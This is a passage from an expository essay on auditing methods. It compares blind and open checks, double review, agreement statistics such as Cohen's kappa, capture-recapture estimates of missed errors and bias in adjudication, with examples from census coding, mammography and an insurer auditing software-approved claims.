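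The study measured what an open check missed. Nobody repeated the check blind under the same conditions, so it is unknown how many of those mistakes a blind check would have caught. It would probably have missed some of them too, since two clerks can misread something in the same way. Statistics Sweden often assumed, as a rule of thumb, that an open check leaves half of the mistakes in place.

### Death certificates in the United States

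The US National Center for Health Statistics coded the medical conditions on almost two million death certificates a year. Starting with the 1970 data, it replaced open checks of this coding with blind ones (Harris and French, 1980, *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*). Two more coders each coded a tenth of the certificates in a batch without seeing the first coder's work, and a computer compared the three sets of codes. If the first coder's error rate, measured mainly against the majority, exceeded 5%, a fourth coder redid the whole batch.

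*An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, a later account by Harris, gives the reason for the change. Studies at the agency and at the Census Bureau had shown that open checkers are biased towards the first coder's work. In some cases they accepted as many as 70% of the wrong codes, but they almost never changed a right code to a wrong one.

An open auditor with the same record at the insurer would catch only 12 of the 40 wrong approvals and raise almost no false alarms. The insurer would then report an error rate of about 0.6%. If the auditor missed half the errors, as in the Swedish rule of thumb, the reported rate would be about 1%. Both figures are closer to the true rate than the blind auditor's, but the open auditor misses more errors, as the lenient auditor does.

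Whether an open check is good enough depends partly on how many errors the work contains. Harris compares two checkers who each examine 90 records and accept the batch if they find no more than seven errors. One catches every error and the other misses half. When no more than 4% of the codes are wrong, the two accept almost the same batches. When 14% are wrong, the first accepts the batch about 5% of the time and the second about 71%. An open audit could therefore falsely reassure an insurer that only wanted to know whether its software had become very inaccurate.

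Harris adds that open checking works better for simple coding, such as sex, age and place of birth, while blind checking is much more accurate for medical coding, which requires long training. He bases this on earlier studies but gives no figures for the size of the difference.

One likely reason is that a blind checker also makes mistakes. On the easy Swedish question, the first clerks were wrong on 19 of 1,147 forms. An equally accurate second clerk working blind would have been wrong on about 19 other forms, so the checker would have caused about half of the disagreements. In an open check, a clerk who sees "female" on the form and the code for "male" beside it only has to notice the mismatch.

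### Mammograms read twice

In many European screening programmes, two specialists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Between 2009 and 2011, a programme in the south of the Netherlands alternated monthly between hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader and showing it. *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women* (Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015) reports 44,491 blind and 42,996 open double readings. Because the two procedures alternated within one programme, differences between patients are unlikely to explain the results.

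*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) summarises the Dutch results and adds new ones from 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. The second reader worked blind for about a third of the English women.

| | Dutch, blind | Dutch, open | English, blind | English, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
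| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Share of cancers found | 83.1% | 75.5% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

The last row counts cancers diagnosed between screenings as missed. The Dutch figures for cancers found per 1,000 women are calculated from the share in that row and the number of missed cancers, which was 1.5 per 1,000 women with blind reading and 2.1 with open reading.

In the Netherlands, blind reading found a significantly larger share of the cancers than open reading, although the rise in the number found per 1,000 women could be due to chance. Blind reading also led to about four more recalls of healthy women per 1,000. Weber and colleagues counted about three more needle biopsies per 1,000 women, most of them in women who did not have cancer. A southern Dutch region replaced open double reading with blind double reading in 2015, according to *Trends in the pre-operative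 diagnosis and surgical management*.

In England, blind and open reading found practically the same share of cancers, and blind reading went with fewer recalls instead of more. The difference in recalls probably has to do with how each programme handled disagreements. The Dutch programme recalled every woman either reader wanted to recall, while in England a third reader or a panel decided. Among English women at their first screening, open second readers supported a first reader's recall 74.7% of the time, and blind ones 69.8%. When the second reader agreed with a recall, the case usually skipped the third reader or panel, so blinding would have sent them more doubtful recalls, which they could cancel.

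Blinding cannot explain all of the English difference. First readers do not see anyone else's decision, but they also recalled fewer women where the second reader worked blind (5.09% compared with 5.35%). That gap is larger than the one in final recalls, so the centres that used blind reading may have had more experienced readers or different patients. Cooper and colleagues found a similar fall in recalls at the six centres that used both methods, which makes a real effect more likely, although blinding was not assigned at random there either.

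#### When the first reader found nothing

An auditor in an open audit of approvals can see that every claim was approved. The closest equivalent in breast screening is a second reader who can see that the first reader found nothing suspicious. In England, second readers recalled 2.3% of the women whom the first reader had passed at their first screening, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. On this evidence, seeing "approved" would do little harm.

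The Dutch results point the other way. There, the first reader's recall was final, so a second reader could add recalls only among women the first reader had passed. Unless the first readers changed their habits from month to month, the second readers must have objected more often when they couldn't see the first decision.

The consequences of an objection may explain the conflict. In the Netherlands, a woman went straight to hospital even if only one reader objected, while in England another reader looked at her images. A Dutch reader who knew that a colleague had seen nothing therefore had more reason to hold back. If this explanation is right, the insurer's auditors would be easier to influence when every flag triggers a demand for repayment than when it only leads to a second look.

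#### Who made the first decision

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examines a Scottish service in which second readers start blind but can choose to see the first reader's opinion. Eleven readers, in 81 pairings, had judged 83,265 sets of mammograms. They agreed more often when the more experienced reader of the pair went first. Independent readers given similar cases should agree equally often whichever of them goes first. The less experienced readers were therefore probably looking up the first opinion and following it, although the records don't show who looked.

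de Vries and colleagues found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it detected. With 712 cancers among 81 pairs, or about nine per pair, they could have missed a fairly large one.

The Scottish pattern casts doubt on Lyberg's suggestion that an office should use its best coders for the first coding instead of the checking. He reasoned that an open check removes about half of the mistakes whoever does it. If the better coders err on 10% of cases and the weaker ones on 20%, putting the better ones first leaves an error rate of 5% instead of 10%. But if weak checkers defer to strong colleagues, as they seem to have done in Scotland, they will remove less than half. The insurer's software is right on 98% of its approvals, so a junior auditor might defer to it as if it were a very experienced colleague.

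*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares AI with radiologists as first readers. The AI found about as many of the cancers as the average radiologist who read first (83.6% compared with 84.3%), but it raised many more false alarms. After the second reader's decision, the share found was 85.2% when the AI had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. Second readers may have learned to discount the AI's warnings, including the correct ones. These figures don't compare blind with open reading, so they don't show whether hiding the AI's answer would have helped.

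### Peer review of radiology reports

Radiology departments also review finished reports, which is closer to the insurer's audit than a second reading that helps decide a patient's care. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a second doctor reviews a random share of examinations, knowing the first doctor's conclusions. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* reports that the two doctors typically disagree on less than 10% of examinations, and warns of bias if the auditor is a subordinate of the person under review.

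*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* reports that when radiologists read the same images blind in research studies, they sometimes disagree on 30% or more of them. Some people think peer reviewers report so few disagreements because they are reluctant to criticise colleagues. Blind review would make it harder for reviewers to spare their colleagues.

However, blinding may explain little of the gap. Most disagreements in peer review concern something that the first radiologist missed, and research studies include more abnormal images, so there is more to miss. If abnormal images were three times as common in a research study as in a hospital, the disagreement rate could rise from 10% to 30% even if people reviewed them in the same way. Researchers also ask readers to record more kinds of findings than an ordinary report contains. To measure the effect of blinding,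 a department would need comparable reviewers to judge the same images with and without the first report.

An auditor of software has no colleague to protect, so such reluctance should matter less at the insurer. It could still arise if the auditor works for the manager who bought the software.

### What a blind check costs

Lyberg describes blind checks as more expensive, slower and more disruptive than open ones, and says that with blind checks supervisors tend to notice later when a coder's work is getting worse. But blind checks detect more errors and show more clearly what kinds occur. Statistics Sweden had largely switched to them by the time he wrote, though cost had kept it from using them throughout the 1970 census.

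Much of the extra cost of a blind check comes from doing the work again and then settling the disagreements. Suppose second clerks had coded the 548 Swedish industry answers blind, with the same error rate as the first clerks but never on the same answers. The two sets of codes would have differed on 160 answers, 80 that the first clerks got wrong and 80 that the second clerks got wrong. Someone would then have had to settle almost a third of all the answers. In the open check, the checker's decision was final.

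Blind second reading doesn't add this extra work in a screening programme that already reads every mammogram twice, since the second reader has to examine the images anyway. But it led to extra recalls and biopsies in the Netherlands and extra reviews in England. English readers disagreed about 3.57% of women when the second reader worked blind and 3.37% when they didn't, which adds two cases per 1,000 women for a third reader or panel to review.

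Hiding the first answer also used to take extra work. Lyberg mentions clerks masking codes on the original form, copying forms or writing their codes on separate sheets. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes full blinding as too complex for routine use before Dutch screening became digital, so second readers tried not to look. In the English system, a setting replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". Second readers could still find the decision in the paper notes, but they seldom had time.

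Organisations can also save money by checking less. In 1982, the US health statistics agency switched from two blind checkers to one for its medical coding and reduced its samples. Harris reports that these changes together cut the annual resources spent on measuring the quality of three coding operations by 75%. But the agency became slower to notice bad work. A batch of death certificates with 10% of its codes wrong had virtually no chance of passing under the old sampling plan, but a 30% chance under the new one.

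### Whether judgement explains the pattern

Harris's contrast between simple and medical coding suggests using an open check where the answer is plain and a blind one where it takes judgement. This makes sense because an earlier answer can more easily sway someone interpreting ambiguous evidence. The other results only partly support this rule.

The Swedish study can't show whether blinding helps more on hard questions, because it had only an open check, and the comparison needs both a blind and an open check of the harder and easier questions. Its figures seem to fit the idea, since the open check removed a smaller share of mistakes on the harder question. But people who work blind also struggle with hard questions. Even the three skilled coders disagreed far more often about industry than about household relationships.

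Blinding the second check of mammograms raised the share of cancers found by almost eight percentage points in the Netherlands but didn't raise it in England. Reading a mammogram takes judgement in both countries, so the amount of judgement can't explain the difference. What happens after an objection may explain some of it, and the English centres may have differed in ways that hid an effect. The Scottish results suggest that the standing of whoever decided first also matters.

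Even so, the rule is a reasonable starting point for the insurer, which can apply it separately to each question within a claim. An auditor can usually tell easily whether the software paid the same invoice twice or whether the amount matches the price list, so these checks can be done with the software's answer in view. Whether the December physiotherapy session counts towards 2025 depends on how the auditor reads the policy, so the auditor should answer that question blind. The auditor must answer it before the others, because checking the amount paid reveals that the software approved the claim.

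## Two auditors on the same case

Even a blind auditor misses one wrong approval in five. To catch some of these, the insurer could use *double review*, giving each of its 2,000 sampled claims to a second auditor who sees neither the software's decision nor the first auditor's verdict. Suppose the two auditors are equally accurate and their mistakes are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among claims with the same correct decision, a mistake by one auditor doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both auditors then miss a wrong approval with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so at least one of them catches 96% of the wrong approvals, or about 38 of 40.

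A second auditor also adds false alarms. Each auditor flags 2% of the 1,960 correct approvals, mostly different ones, so together they flag about 78. The insurer then has 116 flagged claims to settle, two-thirds of which the software had decided correctly. Both auditors flag 26 of these claims, nearly all of them real errors, and they disagree about the other 90.

### Rules for combining verdicts

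Instead of having someone settle the flagged claims, the insurer could combine the verdicts by a fixed rule.

| A claim counts as wrong if | Wrong approvals caught (of 40) | Right approvals flagged (of 1,960) | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only auditor flags it | 32 | 39 | 3.56% |
| Either of two flags it | 38 | 78 | 5.80% |
| Both of two flag it | 26 | 1 | 1.32% |
| At least two of three flag it | 36 | 2 | 1.91% |

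The "either" rule misses the fewest errors but gives an error rate almost three times the true one. The Dutch breast-screening programme used this rule to decide on recalls, but an insurer that wants its money back has more reason to use the "both" rule, which would rarely lead it to accuse a clinic wrongly. A majority of three auditors misses few errors and wrongly reports few, if the auditors' mistakes are independent.

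Two of these rules need fewer readings than they seem to. Under the "both" rule, the second auditor only reads the 71 claims that the first one flagged. Under the majority rule, the third auditor only reads the 90 claims on which the first two differ, for a total of 4,090 readings instead of 6,000. According to Lyberg, the 1970 censuses in the United States and Sweden used a third coder this way. Harris used similar reasoning to justify the American health statistics agency's later move from three coders to two. All three coders had agreed on 90.3% of the codes on death certificates, and two had outvoted the third on about 9%. In a third of those split cases, the first two coders would already have agreed, so two coders could settle more than 93% of the codes.

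Sending the second auditor only flagged claims saves work, but an auditor who knows the claims were all flagged will expect to find errors. The insurer should therefore mix in some claims that the first auditor passed.

### When the same errors are hard for everyone

Conditional independence fails if some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 20 of the 40 wrong approvals are easy, and every auditor catches them. The other 20 are hard, and each auditor catches 60% of them. Average sensitivity is still 80%. But two auditors together catch all 20 easy errors and 84% of the hard ones, which is about 37 errors, or 92%. They miss 8%, twice the 4% that independence predicts. A majority of three catches only 82%, slightly more than the 80% that one auditor catches.

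If two equally skilled auditors find the same errors hard, the share that both miss is

(1 − Se)² + V

where Se is their average sensitivity and V is the variance, across errors, of the chance that an auditor catches the error. In the example, V is 0.04, which doubles the share missed from 0.04 to 0.08. V is never negative, so differences in difficulty can only reduce what a second auditor of the same kind adds.

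Two auditors can catch more errors together if they have opposite strengths. Suppose one catches every mistake about dates and 60% of the rest, while the other catches 60% of the date mistakes and all of the rest. If half of the errors concern dates, each auditor has a sensitivity of 80%, but together they catch every error. The insurer would therefore gain more by pairing a policy specialist with a billing specialist than by pairing two people with the same training.

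Language models from different companies might seem to offer this kind of variety, but recent measurements suggest that they often fail on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent judges:

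effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For Kohli's panel the result is 2.2, and at that correlation adding more models could not raise it above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%.

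A third of the items were those on which people disagreed most, so some of these shared mistakes may come from reading an ambiguous sentence the same way. Kohli's prediction of 94% allows for difficulty, but only by sorting items into three broad groups. The panel also did no better than its best model in a test with a different kind of reasoning, getting 88.7% of items right compared with the model's 91.2%.

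More capable models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. On one benchmark each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Two auditors with 80% sensitivity and the same correlation between their misses would together catch 87% of the insurer's wrong approvals, compared with 96% if their misses were independent.

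Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones made its errors more independent, since the two groups tended to fail on different questions. However, eleven strong and weak models together reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three strong ones alone. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number describes how much independent information a panel holds and does not predict how often its majority is right.

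### Agreement and kappa

Organisations often report how often their auditors agree, because they can calculate this rate without reference labels. *Raw agreement* is the share of cases on which two auditors give the same verdict. If their mistakes are independent, the insurer's two auditors agree on about 1,910 of the 2,000 claims, or 95.5%. But if each had flagged 71 claims at random, they would still have agreed on 93.1%, because both pass nearly every claim. Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability* gives a similar example, in which two coders who each put 90% of items in one category at random agree on 82% of them.

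Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The observed agreement is *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each auditor kept the same number of flags but distributed them at random. For the insurer, *p*ₑ = 0.0356² + 0.9644² = 0.931, so κ = (0.955 − 0.931)/(1 − 0.931), or about 0.35. A κ this low does not necessarily mean that the auditors are poor, though many readers would take it that way. If half of all approvals were wrong, the same two auditors, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a κ of 0.63, although their raw agreement would drop to 82%.

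Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this combination of high agreement and low κ a paradox, and *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* describes doctors' long-standing unhappiness with κ. As a remedy, *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* proposes balancing the two kinds of case when planning a reliability study. That would raise the insurer's κ, but the insurer would learn little about ordinary audits, where errors are rare and auditors may demand more evidence before they report one.

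The low κ does contain useful information. When one of the insurer's auditors flags a claim, the other flags it only 37% of the time, but they agree on 98% of passes. Reporting these two percentages would be clearer than reporting κ or raw agreement, because they show that almost all the disagreement is about which claims to flag. None of these figures measures accuracy.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

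Suppose both auditors learned from a manual that wrongly says the invoice date decides the policy year. Of the 40 wrong approvals, 25 are sessions booked to the wrong year, and both auditors pass all 25. Each catches 12 of the other 15 errors. For simplicity, assume neither flags any correct approvals.

| | Second auditor flags | Second auditor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor flags | 10 | 2 | 12 |
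| First auditor passes | 2 | 1,986 | 1,988 |
| Total | 12 | 1,988 | 2,000 |

The auditors agree on 99.8% of claims, and κ is 0.83. But each catches only 30% of the errors, and together they catch 14 of the 40. If each had independently caught 80% of the errors, again without false alarms, κ would have been about 0.80. The value of κ therefore does not indicate that the manual is wrong.

In an open audit, the software's answer can have the same effect as the manual. If both auditors tend to accept an approval because they can see it, they will miss many of the same errors, and they will agree partly because both followed the software.

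In the table, both auditors passed 1,986 claims, and 26 of those (1.3%) are wrong. That rate is low, and within the 0.7% to 1.8% that Lyberg cites for agreed occupation codes, but the 26 claims are most of the insurer's 40 errors.

A unanimous verdict is still more likely to be right than a split one. Harris reports that, on death certificates, a code chosen by all three coders was right 98.5% of the time, while a code chosen by only two was right slightly less than 80% of the time. But unanimous codes were ten times as common as split ones, so they still accounted for about two-fifths of the wrong majority codes. In Kohli's experiment, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on only 90.9% of them. If the models had erred independently, each unanimous verdict would have been almost certain to be right.

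Two careless coders can also outvote a careful one. Staff at the US health department rejected the idea that this generally makes good coders look worse, but the figures published by Harris and French are less clear-cut. They classed about 21 coders as good and five as poor, and had an expert recode the same death certificates without seeing anyone else's codes. When two good coders outvoted another good one, the expert agreed with only the outvoted coder in 15.7% of cases. The share was 27.4% when two poor coders outvoted a good one, and 9.3% when two good coders outvoted a poor one.

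Good coders therefore suffered from being grouped with poor ones, though Harris and French thought the effect was smaller than might be expected. Wrong majorities also made coders look better than they were, because each one counted an error against one coder and none against the two who were wrong. Harris and French estimated that this lowered the measured error rate by about 0.4 percentage points for good coders and 0.8 for poor ones. An insurer that scored its auditors against the majority would similarly tend to understate the gap between its weakest auditors and the rest.

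### Estimating what both auditors missed

Two auditors who work independently also provide an estimate of how many errors neither of them found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches. Suppose the sample contains *N* errors, and auditors A and B have sensitivities Se_A and Se_B. On average, A finds *N* × Se_A errors, B finds *N* × Se_B, and both find *N* × Se_A × Se_B. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third cancels both sensitivities:

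*N* = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

For the insurer, this gives 32 × 32 / 25.6 = 40. Nobody needs to know the sensitivities beforehand. A found 80% of the 32 errors that B found, and if B's errors are a fair sample of all errors, A found 80% of the total.

Before the insurer can use this method, someone must review all the flagged claims to determine which are actual errors, and remove the false alarms from the counts. Each auditor flags about 71 claims, including about 26 that both flag. With these raw counts, the formula would give 192 errors, an error rate of almost 10%.

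The estimate also depends on conditional independence. With the 20 easy and 20 hard errors, both auditors find 27.2 errors on average, and the formula gives 32 × 32 / 27.2, or about 37.6. B's finds include a disproportionate number of easy errors, so A's sensitivity looks like 85%. The estimate of 37.6 instead of 40 is close enough for the error rate, which comes out at 1.88% instead of 2%. But the auditors have already found 36.8 errors between them, so by this estimate less than one is still missing, when the true number is about three.

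With the faulty manual, the estimate is 12 × 12 / 10, or about 14, and the insurer would conclude that its auditors had found nearly every error. The reviewers in the open audit by Zheng and colleagues would have seemed to miss nothing, since both had rejected all ten of the quality labels that ended up rejected. If two auditors have opposite strengths, the estimate is too high. The pair who together caught every error would have found only 24 errors in common, and the formula would give 43.

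Because an insurer's auditors share manuals, files and policies, the insurer can usually expect their misses to overlap too much. It should then treat the result as a lower estimate of the number of errors.

### A second reading or a new claim

If the insurer mainly wants to recover money, its auditors should usually spend their time on new claims instead of reviewing the same ones twice. Reading the same 2,000 claims again finds about six more wrong approvals, while reading 2,000 new ones finds 32.

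The best way for the insurer to estimate its error rate depends on how many readings it can afford. Suppose it can pay for 4,000, and a reliable judge reviews every flagged claim and removes all false alarms. Reading 4,000 claims once would give an average estimate of 1.6%, with a standard error of 0.20 percentage points. Reading 2,000 claims twice would give 1.92%, with a standard error of 0.31. The root mean square error, which combines bias and chance, is 0.45 points for single reading and 0.32 for double reading, so double reading is better. Below about 1,400 readings in total, chance matters more than the missed errors, and it is better to read new claims than to read the same ones twice.

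Auditing new claims would also be better if the insurer already knew that its auditors caught 80% of errors, because it could divide 1.6% by 0.8 to estimate the true error rate. Much of the value of the second reading therefore comes from showing how many errors the first one missed.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, in studies that rank systems on a fixed budget, rating *n* documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. This favours auditing new cases over auditing the same cases twice when the aim is a ranking that a repeat of the study would reproduce. A stable ranking can still be wrong if the auditors consistently miss more of one system's errors.

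Whichever it chooses, the insurer should base its margin of error on the number of claims, not the number of readings, because two verdicts on the same claim are not independent observations of the software. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 questions from one category of a benchmark, with ten model verdicts per question. In 28% of the samples, a test that treated all 1,000 verdicts as independent found a significant difference between two sets of answers, while a test based on the 100 questions did not. In two other categories, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

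Second readings are more useful when the insurer chooses the claims well. If the second auditor reads only the 71 claims that the first one flagged, those readings remove 38 of the 39 false alarms, but also six real errors. To find missed errors, the second auditor has to read claims that the first one passed, and the insurer could start with difficult ones, such as those for sessions near the end of the year. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) similarly argues that a model should pick out training examples that are probably mislabelled for another check, instead of choosing examples at random. But a sample chosen this way contains more errors than a random one, so the insurer would also need second readings of some randomly chosen claims to estimate how many errors remain in the rest.

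*Deep Active Re-Labeling* also proposes sending doubtful examples back to the same annotator, which avoids hiring several. That can correct a slip but not a misreading of the policy. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that methods that collect several labels for an item tend to train better classifiers than those that rely on the single best annotator. The insurer should likewise give the second reading of a difficult claim to someone else, preferably someone who did not learn the policy from the same manual.

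## Settling disagreements, and the bias from checking only the disagreements

*Adjudication* is a further judgement that settles a case on which earlier judgements differ. When two auditors read the same claim and disagree, the adjudicator decides which of them was right. When only one auditor reads it, any approval by the software that the auditor flags is a disputed case. Either way, the adjudicator normally sees only claims to which someone has objected.

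### Forms of adjudication

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to settle disagreements between doctors who grade photographs of the retina. A senior colleague can decide, the graders can discuss the case until they all agree, or three or more independent graders can decide by majority vote.

Having a senior person settle disagreements gives rank the most influence. This makes sense if that person knows the policy best, but they will misapply any rule they misread in every dispute about it. An arbiter who knows which auditor gave each verdict may also side with the one they trust more.

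In a discussion, the auditor who noticed the treatment date on the December physiotherapy claim can point it out to the one who didn't. A vote doesn't allow this, so in Lyberg's example two hasty coders could outvote the one who read on to the second instruction. But later speakers in a discussion hear the first opinion before giving their own, and a junior auditor may give way to a senior one without being convinced. In the Scottish screening service, less experienced readers seem to have deferred to experienced colleagues even without meeting them. The insurer can reduce this risk by having each auditor write down a verdict and a reason before the discussion, and by letting the most junior speak first.

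A vote by another auditor who cannot see the earlier verdicts removes the influence of rank and of the first opinion, but it does not correct misunderstandings that auditors share. For example, if auditors catch only 30% of sessions booked to the wrong year, a third auditor will settle 70% of the disputes about such sessions incorrectly.

### What discussion added to a vote

Krause and colleagues compared voting with discussion as ways to settle disagreements between graders. Three retina specialists independently used a five-step scale to grade 1,958 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They then reviewed every photograph they had graded differently, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until they agreed.

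Each specialist had at first recognised between 74.4% and 82.1% of the photographs that showed moderate or worse disease according to the final grades. A majority of the three had recognised 88.1%, and they identified the remaining 11.9% only through discussion. False alarms were rare, with a specificity of 99% for each specialist.

Some disputes concerned specks of dust on the lens that looked like lesions. Others arose because the definitions of the grades were ambiguous, and many of these disputes disappeared once the specialists had agreed on more precise definitions. The specialists also discovered that some of them had used a different rule for a related condition, a swelling at the centre of the retina, so the team reassessed every photograph that might show it. Similarly, if a dispute reveals that an auditor has misread the rule about the policy year, the insurer should reopen all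 the year-end claims, including those on which everybody agreed.

The figure of 88.1% probably overstates how often the majority recognised moderate or worse disease. Nobody reviewed a photograph when all three specialists gave it the same grade, so if all three were too mild, their grade became the reference label. If this happened to 5% of the photographs with moderate or worse disease, the true figure is about 84%. The specialists also set the standard used to judge their own first grades.

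Adjudicated labels still proved useful for developing software. Krause and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, measured how well their model separated moderate or worse disease from milder cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against the adjudicated labels, it scored 0.986, up from 0.942 for an earlier model. The gain was smaller against the majority's labels, so a team that relied on a vote would have underestimated its progress. The weakness of a vote among specialists does not depend on these models, which are long out of date.

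### Blind adjudication

In *blind adjudication*, the adjudicator sees the evidence but not who gave which answer. The insurer can withhold the competing answers, or show them in random order without their sources.

An adjudicator who can't see the two earlier answers gives another independent reading, but seeing them helps the adjudicator know where to look. For the December session, the two answers might be "approve, first session of 2026" and "deny, treated on 29 December after ten sessions that year". An adjudicator who reads both is unlikely to overlook the treatment date, but one who reads neither may repeat the first auditor's mistake. The insurer can get both benefits by locking the adjudicator's own answer before revealing the other two. The form should also allow a third answer, because both earlier answers may be wrong.

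Removing the names hides little if the audit covers only approved claims, because the adjudicator and the auditors then know that the software approved every claim.

An adjudicator who receives only disputed claims will expect to find errors, as a second auditor would. Of the 71 claims that the insurer's single auditor flags, 32 are real errors, or 45%. If the insurer mixed in 200 claims that the auditor had passed, without marking them, the share of real errors among the claims the adjudicator receives would fall to about 12%.

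### The errors nobody looks at again

Suppose the insurer's adjudicator never makes a mistake. The adjudicator reviews the 71 flagged claims, upholds 32 flags and clears the other 39 approvals. The insurer reports an error rate of 1.6%, but the true rate is 2%. The auditor passed the other eight wrong approvals, so the adjudicator never saw them.

Such a figure can be too low even though every error in it is real, because a perfect review of the flagged claims produces an error rate of *p* × Se, the true error rate multiplied by the auditor's sensitivity. If the lenient auditor, who catches half of the errors, had read the sample, the same adjudicator would have confirmed an error rate of 1%. If an auditor who had learned from the faulty manual had read it and caught 12 of the 40 errors, the rate would have been 0.6%.

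Adjudication still brought the insurer's figure closer to the truth than the unadjudicated rate of 3.56%, but it can also make an estimate worse. At a true error rate of 9.1%, the auditor's misses and false alarms cancel out, so perfect adjudication would lower a correct estimate of 9.1% to 7.3%. Removing all the false alarms improves the estimate only if there were more than twice as many false alarms as misses.

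The insurer would make a worse mistake if it used the adjudicated results as reference labels to evaluate the auditor. The record would contain only the 32 errors the auditor caught, so the auditor's sensitivity would appear to be 100%. The eight errors the auditor missed would count as correct approvals.

A review of flagged claims can only lower the reported error rate, however bad the adjudicator is. An adjudicator who tossed a coin would clear about half of the 71 approvals, and the insurer would report an error rate of 1.8%. This happens to be closer to the true rate than the 1.6% it would report with an infallible adjudicator, although more than half of the errors counted in the 1.8% would be false alarms.

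Breast screening offers an example of arbitrators being more accurate than the whole process. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, arbitrators recognised 91.2% of the cancers in the examinations that reached them, but the whole reading process recognised only 74.0% because many cancers never reached an arbitrator.

Double review raises the adjudicated rate to 1.92% if the auditors' mistakes are independent, but only to 0.7% if both auditors learned from the faulty manual.

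### Checking some of the claims that passed

The remedy is to send the adjudicator a random sample of the claims that nobody flagged. With a single auditor there are 1,929 of these, and eight of them are wrong. Checking 200 of them would take almost three times as much work as reviewing the 71 flagged claims and would find 0.8 errors on average.

The corrected estimate would be very imprecise. About 42% of the time, the adjudicator would find no errors among the 200. The insurer's estimate would then stay at 1.6%, although finding none is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to about 27 missed errors in the whole unflagged pile. One error would stand for nearly ten in that pile and raise the estimate to about 2.1%. Two errors would raise it to 2.6%. The check removes a bias of 0.4 percentage points on average, but it adds a standard error of about the same size. In any one year, the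 corrected rate could easily be further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

A check of 200 claims is more useful for catching a badly mistaken auditor. The auditor with the faulty manual passes 28 wrong approvals. A random check of 200 passed claims would find at least one of them about 95% of the time, provided the adjudicator had not learned from the same manual. An insurer that audits every month could also combine a year's checks, as long as the software and the auditors stayed much the same.

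Targeted checks find more errors. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an AI "safety net" prompted radiologists to look again at examinations it had flagged as suspicious. They saw the prompt in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, and 204 of the women had cancer. The yield depends on the threshold for flagging a case. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI system sent 1,345 cases to additional arbitration, which led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses. In a simulation, a stricter threshold would have sent 896 cases and still found ten of the 11 cancers.

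The insurer could have a language model search the passed claims in the same way, but it would still need some random checks, because a model that also relied on the invoice date would leave the decision on every December session unchanged.

### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Microbiologists argued about the same shortcut in the 1990s. New tests that multiplied a microbe's genetic material could detect chlamydia infections that laboratories missed when they tried to culture the bacteria. If researchers treated the culture result as the truth, each of these extra infections counted as a false alarm. Many researchers therefore retested the specimens on which the two methods differed, and reclassified a patient as infected if a further test confirmed the new test's result. They called this *discrepant analysis*.

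Green, Black and Johnson explained the reason for the method in 1998. When a new test is more sensitive than the reference test, it may detect a substantial number of infected people whom the reference test misses. Treating all of them as healthy would count the new test's correct results as errors. Defenders of the method accepted that it was imperfect but claimed that its estimates of specificity were typically less biased than those based on culture alone.

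Hadgu rejected this claim in *Discrepant analysis* (1999). Using a published example, he argued that the method could overstate both sensitivity and specificity by clinically important amounts. He also objected on principle to letting a new test help decide who is infected. Discrepant analysis allows this because a patient gets the further test only if the new test contradicts the old one.

An example in FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) helps explain how both sides could find support. Of 220 people, 51 have a disease. An old test and a new test agree on 211 of the 220 and differ on nine. A third test, which is always right, agrees with the new test on eight of the nine. Researchers who correct the old test's results on those eight, and assume the 211 shared results are right, get the figures in the last column.

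| New test's accuracy | True figure | Judged by the old test | After retesting the nine disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.3% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| Specificity | 99.4% | 97.2% | 100% |

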